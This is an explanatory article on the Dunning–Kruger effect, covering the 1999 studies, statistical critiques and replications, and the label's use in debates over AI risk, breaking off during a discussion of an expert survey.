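# The Dunning–Kruger effect in arguments about AI risk and in research on language models' confidence

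## What Kruger and Dunning found in 1999

The Dunning–Kruger effect is the finding that people who score low on a task overestimate their performance more than people who score high on it. It is named after the psychologists David Dunning and Justin Kruger, who worked together at Cornell University in the late 1990s. Their 1999 paper, *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, reported four studies in which students took a test and then guessed how well they had done. According to *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (McIntosh and Della Sala, 2022), the paper had nearly 7,000 citations by early 2022. The two psychologists did not coin the label. In an interview for Nautilus' *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do* (2026), Dunning recalled that someone on the internet began writing about a "Dunning-Kruger syndrome" years later and put up a Wikipedia page.

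People now commonly use the phrase to dismiss an opponent, including in disputes over whether advanced AI is dangerous. Researchers have also borrowed the experiments' design to test whether language models, the programs behind chatbots, are most overconfident on the tasks they do worst. Both groups assume that the 1999 paper established something fairly specific.

### Scores, guesses and quartiles

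In all four studies, students took a test and then estimated their own standing. Most of the estimates were percentile ranks, where 0 meant the very bottom, 50 exactly average and 99 the very top. Kruger and Dunning scored the tests against an answer key or the judgments of a panel of experts. They ranked the students by actual score, divided them into four groups of about equal size (quartiles), and averaged the actual and estimated results within each group. The effect is the gap between those two averages and the way it changes from the bottom quartile to the top.

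Moore and Healy (2008) distinguished three kinds of overconfidence in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*. A student who gets three questions right on a ten-question quiz but thinks she got five is overestimating her score. If she thinks she beat half the class when she beat only a tenth of it, her error is overplacement, which concerns rank. Overprecision is being surer of a belief than the evidence warrants. For example, she might repeatedly give ranges that she is 90 percent sure contain the true answer, when only half of them do. A related term, calibration, is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. A well-calibrated student is right about seven times in ten when she reports 70 percent confidence.

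The 1999 paper measured overestimation and overplacement, but not overprecision. It used the word "overestimate" for both errors it measured, even though they can go in opposite directions. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their scores yet believe that they did worse than others.

### The dual-burden account

Kruger and Dunning argued that in some fields, people who lack skill both perform badly and misjudge how well they did, an explanation now known as the dual-burden account. They reasoned that in these fields, metacognition, the ability to judge one's own thinking, draws on the same knowledge as the task itself. A writer who does not know a rule of grammar will break it and will not notice the mistake on rereading. Since people generally pick the answer that looks best to them, someone who cannot see that an answer is bad will assume that it is good.

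The account also predicts that poor performers will be worse at recognizing competence in other people, and will therefore learn little about themselves from watching better performers. It predicts that teaching them the skill will make them see how badly they did before they learned it. The third and fourth studies tested these predictions.

Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, notes that the pattern of misjudgment exists whatever its cause, which is the point in dispute. The pattern and the dual-burden account of its cause therefore need separate evidence.

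### Jokes, logic and grammar

The first study concerned humor. Sixty-five Cornell undergraduates rated how funny 30 jokes were, and their score was the correlation between their ratings and those of a panel of professional comedians. (Eight comedians replied, but Kruger and Dunning excluded one whose ratings did not agree with the others'.) The students then ranked their own ability to recognize what is funny. On average they placed themselves at the 66th percentile, though the average percentile rank in any group is 50 by definition. The 16 students in the bottom quartile scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 58th. Students in the top quartile placed themselves somewhat too low.

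Kruger and Dunning acknowledged that a student who disagrees with seven comedians may simply have different taste. Their second study tested logical reasoning instead, using 20 questions from a preparation guide for the American law school entrance test and 45 students. This time the students also estimated how many questions they had answered correctly. Students can guess too high a percentile by overrating themselves or by underrating their classmates, but only the first error affects their estimate of how many answers they got right.

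The bottom quartile, 11 students, scored at the 12th percentile but guessed they were at the 62nd. They averaged 9.6 right answers and believed they had 14.2. The top quartile scored at the 86th percentile and guessed the 68th. As a group, the 45 students ranked themselves too high, but their score estimates were about right, averaging 13.3 right answers when the actual average was 12.9. Students' estimates correlated only weakly with their actual performance (.05 to .19), and in a group of that size, such correlations can't be distinguished from zero.

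In the third study, 84 students took a 20-item grammar test. The bottom quartile again overestimated its standing, placing itself at the 61st percentile when it was at the 10th. The top quartile estimated its number of right answers almost exactly, at 16.9 against an actual 16.4, but placed itself at the 70th percentile when it was at the 89th. Kruger and Dunning concluded that these students judged their own performance accurately but overestimated their classmates, assuming that others had also found the test manageable. Psychologists call this error the false-consensus effect.

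A second phase tested this interpretation. Four to six weeks later, all 17 students from the bottom quartile and all 19 from the top returned at Kruger and Dunning's invitation. Each graded five other students' tests, whose scores had the same average and spread as those of the whole class. The grades that top students gave correlated with the true scores at .66 on average, compared with .37 for bottom students. Everyone then looked at their own test again and made new estimates. The top group raised its percentile guesses but didn't change its estimates of how many answers it had got right, as one would expect if its original mistake had been about how well other people did. The bottom group did not lower its estimates, even though it had just seen better work than its own.

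This is the paper's most direct evidence that weak performers judge other people's work less well, but it is thin. Each student's correlation is based on five tests, and the difference between the two groups, each with fewer than twenty students, only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The basic pattern has stronger support from *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, 2021), which repeated the grammar and logic studies with about 4,000 participants in each.

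### The training experiment

Kruger and Dunning relied most on their fourth study, which gave 140 students ten puzzles of a kind that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Each puzzle shows four cards, say A, 7, B and 4, and a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it must have an odd number on the other." The student has to say which cards to turn over to test the rule. The right answer is A and 4, because an even number behind the A or a vowel behind the 4 would break the rule. Nothing on the back of the 7 could break it, although the card looks relevant.

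Before training, the results resembled those of the earlier studies. The table gives the averages from the three studies in which students estimated both their rank and how many answers they got right.

| Test | Quartile | Actual percentile | Guessed percentile | Items right | Items guessed right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (20 items) | Bottom | 12 | 62 | 9.6 | 14.2 |
| | Top | 86 | 68 | 16.9 | 14.0 |
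| Grammar (20 items) | Bottom | 10 | 61 | 9.2 | 12.9 |
| | Top | 89 | 70 | 16.4 | 16.9 |
| Card puzzles (10 items) | Bottom | 13 | 53 | 0.3 | 5.5 |
| | Top | 90 | 79 | 10 | just under 9 |

After these first estimates, a random half of the students spent about ten minutes on a packet that taught a method for solving such puzzles. The other half spent the same time on an unrelated task. All the students then went back over their own tests and, without changing their answers, marked each one as right or wrong. Finally, they estimated their score and rank again.

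Among students who had started in the bottom quartile, those trained with the packet correctly classified an average of 9.3 of their ten answers as right or wrong, while those without training classified 3.5 correctly. The 19 trained students lowered their estimate of their own score from 5.3 right answers to 1.0, close to the truth. They also lowered their guess at their percentile on the test from 51 to 32, which was still too high. The 18 untrained students did not change their percentile guesses and raised their estimated score slightly, from 5.8 to 6.3.

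Kruger and Dunning valued this result because of an objection they had raised themselves after the first study. When two measures correlate imperfectly, people who are extreme on one are on average less extreme on the other, which is called regression toward the mean. The students with the lowest scores will therefore tend to estimate themselves nearer the middle, even if they are no worse than others at noticing their errors. Students at the very bottom also have almost no room to guess too low. Kruger and Dunning conceded that regression "virtually guarantees" some overestimation in the bottom quartile.

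Kruger and Dunning gave two reasons to doubt that regression alone explained their results. First, regression should produce errors of similar size at both ends, but the bottom quartile was nearly four times as far off as the top. Critics have since attributed this difference to a general upward bias in self-ratings. Second, if students overestimated themselves only because their scores happened to be very low, a lesson after the test should not have changed their estimates, since their scores stayed the same. But the estimates did drop, though only among students who had learned the method. Kruger and Dunning took this to mean that students had missed their errors because they lacked the skill.

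The experiment shows that knowledge can correct a self-estimate, which regression to the mean cannot explain. It is less clear that a lack of knowledge explains the original gap between quartiles. The training packet worked rather like an answer key, and someone given the key to a test they failed will lower their estimate whatever made it too high. Kruger and Dunning also ran a statistical analysis in which students' improved ability to mark their own answers accounted for the whole benefit of training in the bottom quartile. But these students had got almost all ten answers wrong, so the number they judged accurately was nearly equal to ten minus the number they believed were right. For estimated scores, at least, the analysis used nearly the same measurement as both cause and effect.

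The puzzles were also unusual in that every top-quartile student had a perfect score, while the bottom quartile got almost none right. This suggests that a single mistaken method produced most of the errors. Dunning has since reported that the effect is strongest where people hold a systematic misconception, such as the belief that invested money grows in a straight line rather than compounding. Later work tested the dual-burden account with finer measures of metacognition, and the subtitle of *Skill and self-knowledge*, a 2022 experiment on matrix-reasoning puzzles, calls it an "empirical refutation" of the account.

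### Where the authors expected it to fail

The paper's claims are narrower than its reputation suggests. In a footnote, Kruger and Dunning define "incompetent" as less competent than one's peers at a particular task, and they make no claim about anything else the person does. The peers were Cornell undergraduates, so even the bottom quartile had done well enough at school to get into a selective university.

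Kruger and Dunning expected the dual burden only on tasks where knowing what to do is most of what it takes to do it well, as in grammar and logic. Golf also takes physical skill, so a player can understand club selection perfectly, hit the ball into the trees, and know it was a bad shot. Similarly, basketball coaches often cannot play at the level they teach. To overrate themselves, people also need to know enough about a subject to come up with an answer that seems plausible to them. Few overrate their ability to translate Slovenian proverbs or rebuild an engine. On tasks like these, people tend to rate themselves below their peers, as Kruger had found in separate work. Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman replicated that result with 756 participants in *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty* (2022).

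Kruger and Dunning also listed other sources of inflated self-ratings, including wishful thinking and failing to consider how able other people are. They found that students outside the bottom quartile overestimated their percentile rank too, by a little over six points on average, and wrote that their metacognitive analysis could not explain this.

### Two popular versions that the paper does not support

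Low scorers' percentile guesses in the table were less accurate than high scorers' guesses, but they were also lower. Bottom-quartile students placed themselves at the 62nd, 61st and 53rd percentiles, and top-quartile students at the 68th, 70th and 79th. This contradicts the popular claim that the least able people are the most confident, more so than experts. The nearest thing to an exception is the number of right answers students thought they had on the logic test. The bottom quartile guessed 14.2 and the top quartile 14.0, a difference far too small to support a conclusion with groups of 11 and 13. In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Shows that People Don’t Know What They Don’t Know*, an interview with Powell, Dunning said that the effect concerns gaps in expertise, which everyone has. He rejected the cruder claim that stupid people do not know they are stupid, which ignores the effect's connection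 to a particular task.

The other version is a graph in which confidence rises to a peak labeled "Mount Stupid" as a beginner learns a little, falls into a "Valley of Despair", and then climbs slowly as expertise grows. In *Fake Graph* (2020), a teacher who had wanted the curve for a pep talk describes checking the research and finding that Kruger and Dunning had measured something else. McIntosh and Della Sala call the peak "an artistic invention". The 1999 charts have four points along the horizontal axis, one for each quartile of students who took the same test at the same time, so they don't show how anyone's confidence changes from novice to expert.

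Later research on learners found a pattern that partly resembles the curve. *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018) describes experiments in which people learned, case by case, to diagnose fictional "zombie diseases" from symptoms. Complete beginners were not overconfident, but after a few cases their confidence rose well above their accuracy. It then leveled off for a while as their accuracy slowly improved, and later began to rise again. The early surge matches the curve, but the modest start and the absence of a later collapse do not.

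## How noise and a general bias can produce the same chart

Suppose everyone who takes a test guesses their percentile by the same rule. They start at 65 and move up or down by a fifth of the distance between their actual percentile and 50:

guess = 65 + 0.2 × (actual percentile − 50)

The rule describes a group whose guesses are high on average and only weakly related to their actual standing, though nobody follows it consciously. The bottom quarter, at an average percentile of 12.5, guesses 57.5, which is 45 points too high. The top quarter, at 87.5, guesses 72.5, which is 15 points too low. This pattern is much like the one in the 1999 charts, although no group is worse than another at judging itself.

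The weak link between people's guesses and their actual standing is realistic. In Kruger and Dunning's data, the gap between the top and bottom quartiles' guesses was only 8 percent of the gap between their actual standings in logic, 11 percent in grammar and 34 percent on the card puzzles.

Kruger and Dunning argued that regression toward the mean should produce errors of similar size among the lowest and highest scorers, but this is true only if people's guesses average 50. In the table, the 0.2 stays the same and the average guess changes.

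| Quarter | Actual percentile | Error if guesses average 65 | Error if they average 50 | Error if they average 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | +45 | +30 | +15 |
| Second | 37.5 | +25 | +10 | −5 |
| Third | 62.5 | +5 | −10 | −25 |
| Top | 87.5 | −15 | −30 | −45 |

When guesses average 50, the bottom quarter overestimates itself by as much as the top quarter underestimates itself. Adding 15 points to everyone's guess increases the bottom quarter's error and halves the top quarter's. Psychologists have documented such a shift for decades as the better-than-average effect, the tendency of people at most skill levels to rate themselves above average. *Why the unskilled are unaware* (Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, 2008), which Dunning and Kruger co-wrote, cites a survey in which 42 percent of engineers at one company placed their work in the top 5 percent.

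Krueger and Mueller (2002) first made this case against the 1999 paper in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (Krueger is not the Kruger who co-wrote the 1999 paper.) In their replication, the errors at the two ends became symmetrical once they statistically removed either regression or the better-than-average effect. They also tested several variables that might have linked low scores to poor self-estimates, as the dual-burden account requires, and found none that did.

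### Easy tests and hard tests

According to the last column of the table, if a test makes people think they did worse than others, the worst performers should look accurate and the best should look badly mistaken. Burson, Larrick and Klayman tested this prediction in 2006. In one study, described by McIntosh and Della Sala, they made a quiz harder by demanding very precise answers. People at all levels then ranked themselves low, so the bottom group's guesses were fairly accurate and the top group's were far too low.

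This result is easy to confuse with the hard–easy effect, in which people overestimate their own scores on hard tasks but overestimate them less, or even underestimate them, on easy ones. Moore and Healy found that people's estimates of their rank tend to move the other way, because people who struggle with a test do not fully allow for everyone else having struggled too.

Ehrlinger and colleagues objected that the 1999 tests were hard as well. Students averaged 66 percent correct in grammar and 49 percent on the card puzzles, and the bottom quartile still ranked itself above average. This only partly answers Burson, whose argument is about how hard a test feels, because a student who applies a wrong rule to every card puzzle may find the puzzles easy. Their second objection was that trivia and word games are unfamiliar, so people have little idea how they or others will do. Ehrlinger and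 colleagues studied university exams and debate tournaments, where students had experience and earlier feedback, and found that poor performers still overestimated themselves.

The usual pattern is therefore common outside the laboratory, but it depends on where people's guesses are centered. The dual-burden account doesn't explain why a harder quiz would make the least skilled people accurate about their rank.

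### Why guesses follow scores so weakly

Part of the pattern is arithmetic, because a person's error is the guess minus the score. A higher score therefore means a lower error unless the guess rises at least as much. The covariance of score and error is cov(score, guess) − var(score), which is negative whenever guesses rise by less than one point, on average, for each point of score. If guesses are random and as spread out as the scores, the correlation between score and error is about −0.71. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation* (2022), a post on the blog Economics from the Top Down, takes its title from this problem.

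In *Random Number Simulations Reveal How Random Noise Affects the Measurements*, Nuhfer, Cogan and colleagues (2016) showed that noise can produce this chart, using random numbers modeled on a dataset of 1,154 people. As a member of the group explained in Scientific American's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Isn't What You Think It Is*, each of 1,154 fictional people received a random test score and a random self-ranking. On average, the bottom quarter scored at the 12.5th percentile and ranked themselves at the 50th, an overestimate of 37.5 percentile points.

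The simulation shows that a quartile chart can look the same whether everyone is ignorant of their rank or that ignorance is concentrated among low scorers. It does not show that real low scorers know where they stand, since a simulated person at the 12th percentile who guesses the 50th is still wrong. The term "regression" describes the weak link between guesses and scores but does not explain why it is so weak.

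Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Is the Dunning-Kruger Effect real?*, used simulations to separate several possible reasons. Random error in the guesses was not enough by itself. If people's guesses were right on average, even large errors canceled out within each group and the chart barely changed. Three other conditions did flatten the line:

- Luck in the test. The lowest scorers include some capable people who had a bad day, and their accurate view of their own skill then looks like overestimation.
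- A test with a lowest and a highest possible score. People near the bottom have little room to guess too low, and people near the top have little room to guess too high.
- Caution. Someone who has thrown three darts in her life and missed with all of them has only slight evidence that she is worse than other beginners, so she is right to guess a little below average.

Greenberg and Cobeta call the effect fake when it comes from luck or the limits of the test. They call it real when it comes from caution, because people then do misjudge themselves, even if they have good reason to be cautious. They gave intelligence tests to 1,817 Americans. People in the bottom quarter placed themselves at the 63rd percentile, and those in the top quarter placed themselves at the 70th. A simulation that pulled everyone's estimate toward the average and then added six IQ points reproduced this trend almost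 exactly.

Luck in the test is the easiest of these explanations to check, and it seems to account for only a modest part of the pattern. If 80 percent of the variation in scores reflects real skill, correcting for the other 20 percent raises a slope of 0.2 to only 0.25. A more direct remedy is to sort people by one measure of skill and compare their guesses with another. In a 2017 study that Dunning cites, Feld, Sauermann and de Grip sorted economics students by their grades in earlier courses, then compared their exam results with their estimates. The effect was somewhat smaller but still present.

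In 2026 the University of Bath announced that Chris Dawson and David de Meza had found the most able people to be the most overconfident, after allowing for randomness in both scores and predictions in data on thousands of people from large replications. The announcement gives no effect sizes. Correcting for luck in the test could hardly produce this result from slopes as flat as those in the 1999 percentile data, because overconfidence grows with ability only if the slope of predictions against ability is greater than 1. The result presumably depends on how the analysis treats noise in the predictions, which is harder to separate from misjudgment. It also suits the main argument of their paper, *Talking the talk, not walking the walk* (2026), which proposes that overconfidence evolved as a credible signal of ability because mistakes caused by high self-belief harm able people less. Until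 other researchers repeat the analysis, it is a reason for caution about the standard chart but only weak evidence for the opposite pattern.

Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, attribute the pattern to the limits of the scale. Halfway through a statistics exam, 665 students in Moscow predicted their final grade out of 100, with a bonus point for coming within three points. Magnus and Peresetsky modeled each prediction as the student's actual grade plus random error, kept between 0 and 100. The resulting curve was above the actual grades of weak students and below those of strong ones, and they concluded that the effect needs no psychological explanation.

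The limits matter near the ends of a scale, but this conclusion is too strong. The average grade was about 40 and the students' errors had a standard deviation of 13 points, so a typical student was about three standard deviations above zero. To get their closest match to the data, Magnus and Peresetsky had to set the standard deviation of the random error at 29.6, more than twice the students' actual figure. The students' predictions also averaged slightly less than their grades, so there was no general upward bias to explain.

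### Whether low scorers are worse judges of themselves

Low scorers can overestimate their scores by more than high scorers do, even if both are equally good at catching their own mistakes. Suppose that everyone notices half of their mistakes on a 20-question test and never doubts a right answer. Someone with 6 right answers misses 7 of her 14 mistakes and believes she scored 13, which is 7 too high. Someone with 16 right answers misses 2 of her 4 mistakes and believes she scored 18, which is 2 too high. The blog Replication Index points out that low scorers have more mistakes to overlook.

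In 2020, Gignac and Zajenkowski compared 929 people's ratings of their own intelligence with their test results, looking for patterns that a shared rule would not produce. If low scorers have less insight, their self-ratings should be scattered more widely around the trend line, and the line might also bend. The correlation between test score and the size of the scatter was close to zero (−0.05), and they found little sign of a bend. Hiller replied in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* (2023) that the even scatter probably came from how they had recoded the self-ratings. *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* reports that a reanalysis with the recoding Hiller recommended again found no effect.

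Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025), in *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, applied Gignac and Zajenkowski's methods to a nationally representative British birth cohort and got a different result. They combined 18 tests that the children had taken at ages 5, 10 and 16, and compared the result with how the children rated their cleverness and school performance at 10 and 16. Self-ratings followed ability more closely among the more able. This effect did not differ by gender, although boys and men overestimated themselves relative to girls and women. Using 18 tests reduces the role of luck. But children's opinions of their own cleverness may draw on grades, teachers and classmates, and are not estimates of a particular test score. The result supports the view that more able people rate themselves more accurately, but it doesn't identify the cause.

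Jansen and colleagues compared the two explanations more formally, using their replications of the grammar and logic studies. In their model, people begin with a belief about their ability and revise it after seeing how the test went. They may be wrong about whether they got a given question right, with probability ε. If p is the chance that someone of a given ability answers correctly, the chance that this person believes the answer is correct is

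(1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

When ε is 0, people always know whether they were right, and when it is 0.5, they can only guess. Even if ε is the same for everyone, low scorers in the model overestimate their scores and high scorers underestimate theirs, because each person's estimate moves only part of the way from their starting belief to their actual score. A more optimistic starting belief raises the whole line, as the 65 does in the simple formula.

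In both studies, Jansen and colleagues' model fit the data better when ε was higher among low scorers, by a margin far beyond chance. In grammar, the best-fitting ε fell from 0.45 for someone with no right answers to 0.35 for someone with a perfect score, and in logic it fell from 0.50 to 0.35. But letting ε vary reduced the model's squared errors by only about 1 percent in grammar and 1.6 percent in logic. When the researchers grouped the same people into quartiles, the versions with fixed and varying ε were almost indistinguishable. Participants gave just one estimate of their total score after the test, so the researchers had to use the model to infer how well participants could spot individual mistakes.

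In *How Random Noise and a Graphical Convention Subverted Behavioral Scientists' Explanations* (2017), Nuhfer, Fleisher and colleagues studied 1,154 real participants who took a science literacy test and rated their ability to answer its individual questions. Self-ratings generally reflected real competence, although experts judged themselves better than novices did. According to Scientific American, 16.5 percent of students in the bottom quarter significantly overestimated themselves and 3.9 percent significantly underestimated themselves, so nearly 80 percent were reasonably accurate. Dunning objects that broad categories, such as more or less than 20 points off, hide much of the detail in these ratings. The figures contradict the idea that most low scorers are wildly overconfident, but large overestimates were still about four times as common as large underestimates.

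Some of those large overestimates may come from people who were not trying. In *Unskilled but Aware of It*, Nuhfer and Fleisher (2026) used 11,229 pairs of test scores and self-ratings from a low-stakes test. People who click answers at random will score badly and may rate themselves at random too. Nuhfer and Fleisher estimated that such guessers could account for nearly everyone who grossly overestimated themselves.

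### Whether missing skill is the cause

The 1999 training experiment is still the strongest evidence for the dual-burden account, but it does not establish why low scorers' initial estimates were too high.

McIntosh and Della Sala describe a 2019 experiment on the cause of the Dunning–Kruger pattern. People pointed at dots on a touchscreen and estimated how well they had done. Those with poor aim overestimated themselves more and were worse at judging individual attempts. The experimenters then gave people with poor aim larger dots and people with good aim smaller ones, so that everyone hit about half. People with poor aim were still worse at judging individual attempts, but they no longer overestimated their success more than the others did. On this task, poor insight accompanied low skill without producing the Dunning–Kruger pattern.

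*Skill and self-knowledge* extended the question to reasoning. The experimenters measured 151 people's skill on 48 visual puzzles, then gave them 90 more and asked after each one how confident they were. At the end, participants estimated their score and rank. Less skilled participants tended to overestimate themselves more. The correlation between skill and overestimation was −0.57 for rank and −0.43 for score. Luck in the second set could not have created this pattern, because skill was measured on the first set.

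The confidence ratings made it possible to separate two aspects of metacognition. The first is how well a person's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Less skilled people were worse at this, as Kruger and Dunning would expect. The second is how well people use whatever information they have about the puzzle, and skill made no detectable difference to this. Less skilled people were also less confident overall. Someone who cannot work out a puzzle has little information for judging the answer, but they need not also have an impairment in a separate ability to judge themselves.

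The experimenters then estimated how much each factor contributed to the link between low skill and overestimating one's rank. Performance contributed −0.69 and metacognition +0.15, so differences in metacognition slightly weakened the pattern. The performance figure is large partly because the error is calculated by subtracting performance from the estimate. The metacognition figure is more informative because the dual-burden account predicts a negative one.

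These puzzles offered two answers each and probably left weak solvers unsure. The authors allow that people who follow a mistaken rule may be both wrong and confident, as seems to have happened with the card puzzles of 1999. Missing knowledge may therefore cause overestimation when it leaves people with a convincing wrong method, and matter much less when it leaves them guessing.

Low scorers might also know that they did badly and prefer not to admit it. Ehrlinger and colleagues offered incentives for accuracy in three studies, and poor performers' estimates remained inflated. However, *Unskilled and Don't Want to Be Aware of It* (Kim, Chiu and Bregant, 2015) found that the effect was smaller when participants believed that a test of visual puns revealed little about them. Self-image seems to add to the overestimation, at least on some tasks.

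### Three claims under one name

People who mention the Dunning–Kruger effect may be making any of three claims, and the evidence for each is different.

The first claim is that low scorers overestimate themselves more than high scorers do. Results from many ordinary tests support it well, although the pattern can reverse when people estimate their rank on a test that feels hard. These errors can have practical consequences whatever their cause. Dunning cites a class of 95 medical students learning resuscitation, in which 36 failed and only three of those realized it before watching a video of themselves.

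The second claim is that low scorers are worse judges of their own performance. A quartile chart cannot establish this. Confidence ratings on individual questions are better evidence, and they suggest that less skilled people have more trouble telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The evidence that they also make poorer use of the information they have is much weaker.

The third claim, known as the dual-burden account, is that missing skill causes the overestimation. It has the least support as a general explanation, but it remains plausible for tasks on which people confidently apply a wrong rule. To show that it applies to a particular person, one would need a low score and evidence of which rule they are following and how sure they are of it.

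## How the label is used in arguments about AI risk

People who bring up the Dunning–Kruger effect in disputes over AI risk usually suspect that the other side doesn't know enough, but they rarely have a test score for the person they are talking about. Some suspect that people who fear an AI catastrophe don't understand machine learning, the method of training programs on data that underlies modern AI. Others suspect that engineers who dismiss the danger have never studied the arguments that it is real.

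### The label and the plain charge of ignorance

Few uses of the term itself can be attributed to a specific source, and the clearest come from blogs. Intelligibberish's *The Dunning-Kruger Apocalypse*, written in the voice of an AI character, applies it to AI experts who are not worried. The post relies on Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts. P(doom) is slang for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. *Is AI optimism just hope and handwaving* criticizes the belief that people can steer or shut down systems they barely understand, calling it "a sort of Dunning–Kruger effect for complex systems." Both posts criticize people who are not worried, and attributable uses against people who are worried are even harder to find.

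People on both sides often simply accuse the other of ignorance. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who considers the danger grave, collected many of these charges in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). He sorts skeptics into types that include "Wrong Experts" and "Ignorant of Literature", and argues that knowing how to build AI does not qualify someone to judge its safety, just as an expert on cement need not know where to put a building's emergency exits. He also lists the skeptics' charge that safety researchers are "Non-Coders", and replies that people can understand the danger of biological weapons without working in a laboratory.

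Yampolskiy also writes that an intelligent person can hardly study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced. Anyone who holds this view will tend to take continued disagreement as a sign that the skeptic hasn't studied enough, which makes the charge of ignorance very hard to refute. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) goes further, classifying skeptical arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved" and attributing the lack of urgency to "a lack of education".

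Some people who worry about AI risk explain disagreement by something other than the Dunning–Kruger effect. In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), an AI researcher recalls assuming that colleagues must have good reasons for their calm. After ten years in the field, the researcher concluded that the main reasons were "cultural and historical", and pointed to earlier cycles of hype about AI.

In autumn 2026, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander argued over each other's past predictions. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, recalls a 2022 debate about why the language model GPT-3 could not add one trophy to two. Alexander had expected larger models to overcome such failures, Pinker had guessed that they would not, and GPT-4 then got the sum right. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, criticized "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander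 co-wrote. Alexander and his co-authors had named 2027 as their single most likely year, and Pinker pointed out that it was six weeks away. Their median dates were later, as Pinker acknowledges, and in the scenario the AI exterminates humanity in mid-2030. Both men could be right about the other's errors. Other people can check the predictions they cite, whereas accusations of the Dunning–Kruger effect usually offer less to check.

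### The charge as an argument

Spelled out, the argument behind the label has four steps:

1. The opponent lacks a skill.
2. People who lack that skill overrate themselves.
3. The opponent's confidence is therefore unwarranted.
4. One can therefore discount the opponent's view.

Showing that an opponent lacks a skill requires deciding which skill matters and then measuring it. Kruger and Dunning had answer keys for logic and grammar. No one has an answer key for AI catastrophe, because it has not happened, and if the worst forecasts came true, no one would be alive to score them. Knowledge of machine learning, knowledge of the safety arguments and skill at short-term forecasting can all be measured, but no one knows how well any of them predicts being right about catastrophe. Machine-learning skill clearly does not settle who is right. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared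 a Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for their work on neural networks. Field notes that Hinton and Bengio warn that intelligent machines could endanger civilization, while LeCun puts the chance of catastrophe at effectively zero.

The Dunning–Kruger charge is even weaker when applied to a whole camp. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) discusses the view that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, will arrive soon and transform the world. Williams, a philosopher, argues that dismissing this view as charlatanry would be wrong, partly because the people who take it seriously include AI pioneers and forecasters with impressive records.

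Dunning's own view gives the charge some support. Nautilus reports that he still considers the effect most worrying where doing a task and judging it overlap heavily. Forecasting a catastrophe is arguably such a task, since checking a forecast takes much the same reasoning as making one, and years will pass before events show that a forecast was wrong. But this is a reason for everyone who makes such forecasts to be careful, whether or not they predict a catastrophe.

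Unskilled people overrate themselves on average on many tests, but that average does not show whether a particular person does. Nuhfer told McGill University (2021) that only about 5 or 6 percent of people in the science-literacy data were unskilled and unaware of it. People who use the label in an argument also usually reverse the inference, concluding that an opponent is unskilled because the opponent is confident.

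Here is an illustration of why that fails. Suppose a woman places herself at the 80th percentile for reasoning about AI, and that such self-ratings behave as they did on the 1999 logic test, where the bottom quartile's guesses averaged 62 and the top quartile's 68. Suppose also that the guesses in each quartile follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 18, an assumed figure. The height of each curve at 80 shows how common that rating would be in each quartile:

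top quartile: exp(−(80 − 68)² / (2 × 18²)) ≈ 0.80

bottom quartile: exp(−(80 − 62)² / (2 × 18²)) ≈ 0.61

The ratio is about 1.3 to 1 in favor of the top quartile. If she was equally likely to be in either group beforehand, she now has about a 57 percent chance of being in the top one. Only a rating below 65, halfway between the two averages, would favor the bottom quartile. With the averages from the card puzzles, 53 and 79, the same self-rating would favor the top quartile by about 3 to 1. A high self-rating is therefore weak evidence of skill, and not evidence of a lack of it. If the accuser already knows that she scored badly, her confidence adds little to the evidence against her.

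The third step also shifts from how people rate their own ability to how sure they are of a claim about the world. Someone can consider themselves a mediocre forecaster and still be certain that AI will, or will not, kill everyone. That certainty would be overprecision, which the 1999 studies did not measure.

Critics can object to overprecision, or excessive certainty, without mentioning anyone's skill, even when they partly agree with the person they are criticizing. LeCun has called a "hard takeoff", in which AI races past human ability very quickly, "utterly impossible". A contributor to *Transcript and brief response to twitter conversation* replies that such takeoffs are very unlikely but that the phrase is too strong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of the view that advanced AI would kill everyone, argues that an AI takeover is more than 98 percent likely. *If anyone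 builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* rejects his case but considers a takeover plausible.

In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Extremist Belief and Reasoning*, Dunning extends the idea from test scores to beliefs, arguing that people often cannot tell when they lack expertise, which leaves them open to extreme beliefs. In the Nautilus interview, Dunning also cited research in which the people most likely to reject scientific consensus knew the least science but were the most confident of their knowledge. This research is the best precedent for using the label in a public controversy, but it depends on a test of scientific knowledge and on the existence of a consensus. The AI dispute has no comparable consensus on the size of the risk, and each side would write a different test of knowledge.

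An ignorant and overconfident opponent may still be right, because people often hold true beliefs for bad reasons. The opponent's ignorance justifies giving less weight to their word. This matters when they ask to be trusted as an authority, but much less when they have set out an argument, because others can examine the argument without knowing anything about its author.

### What each side can cite

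Field's survey is the best evidence for the claim that experts who aren't worried about AI risk haven't read the work on it. Field emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and roughly 10 percent responded. Respondents rated their familiarity with four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well", and their agreement with statements about risk.

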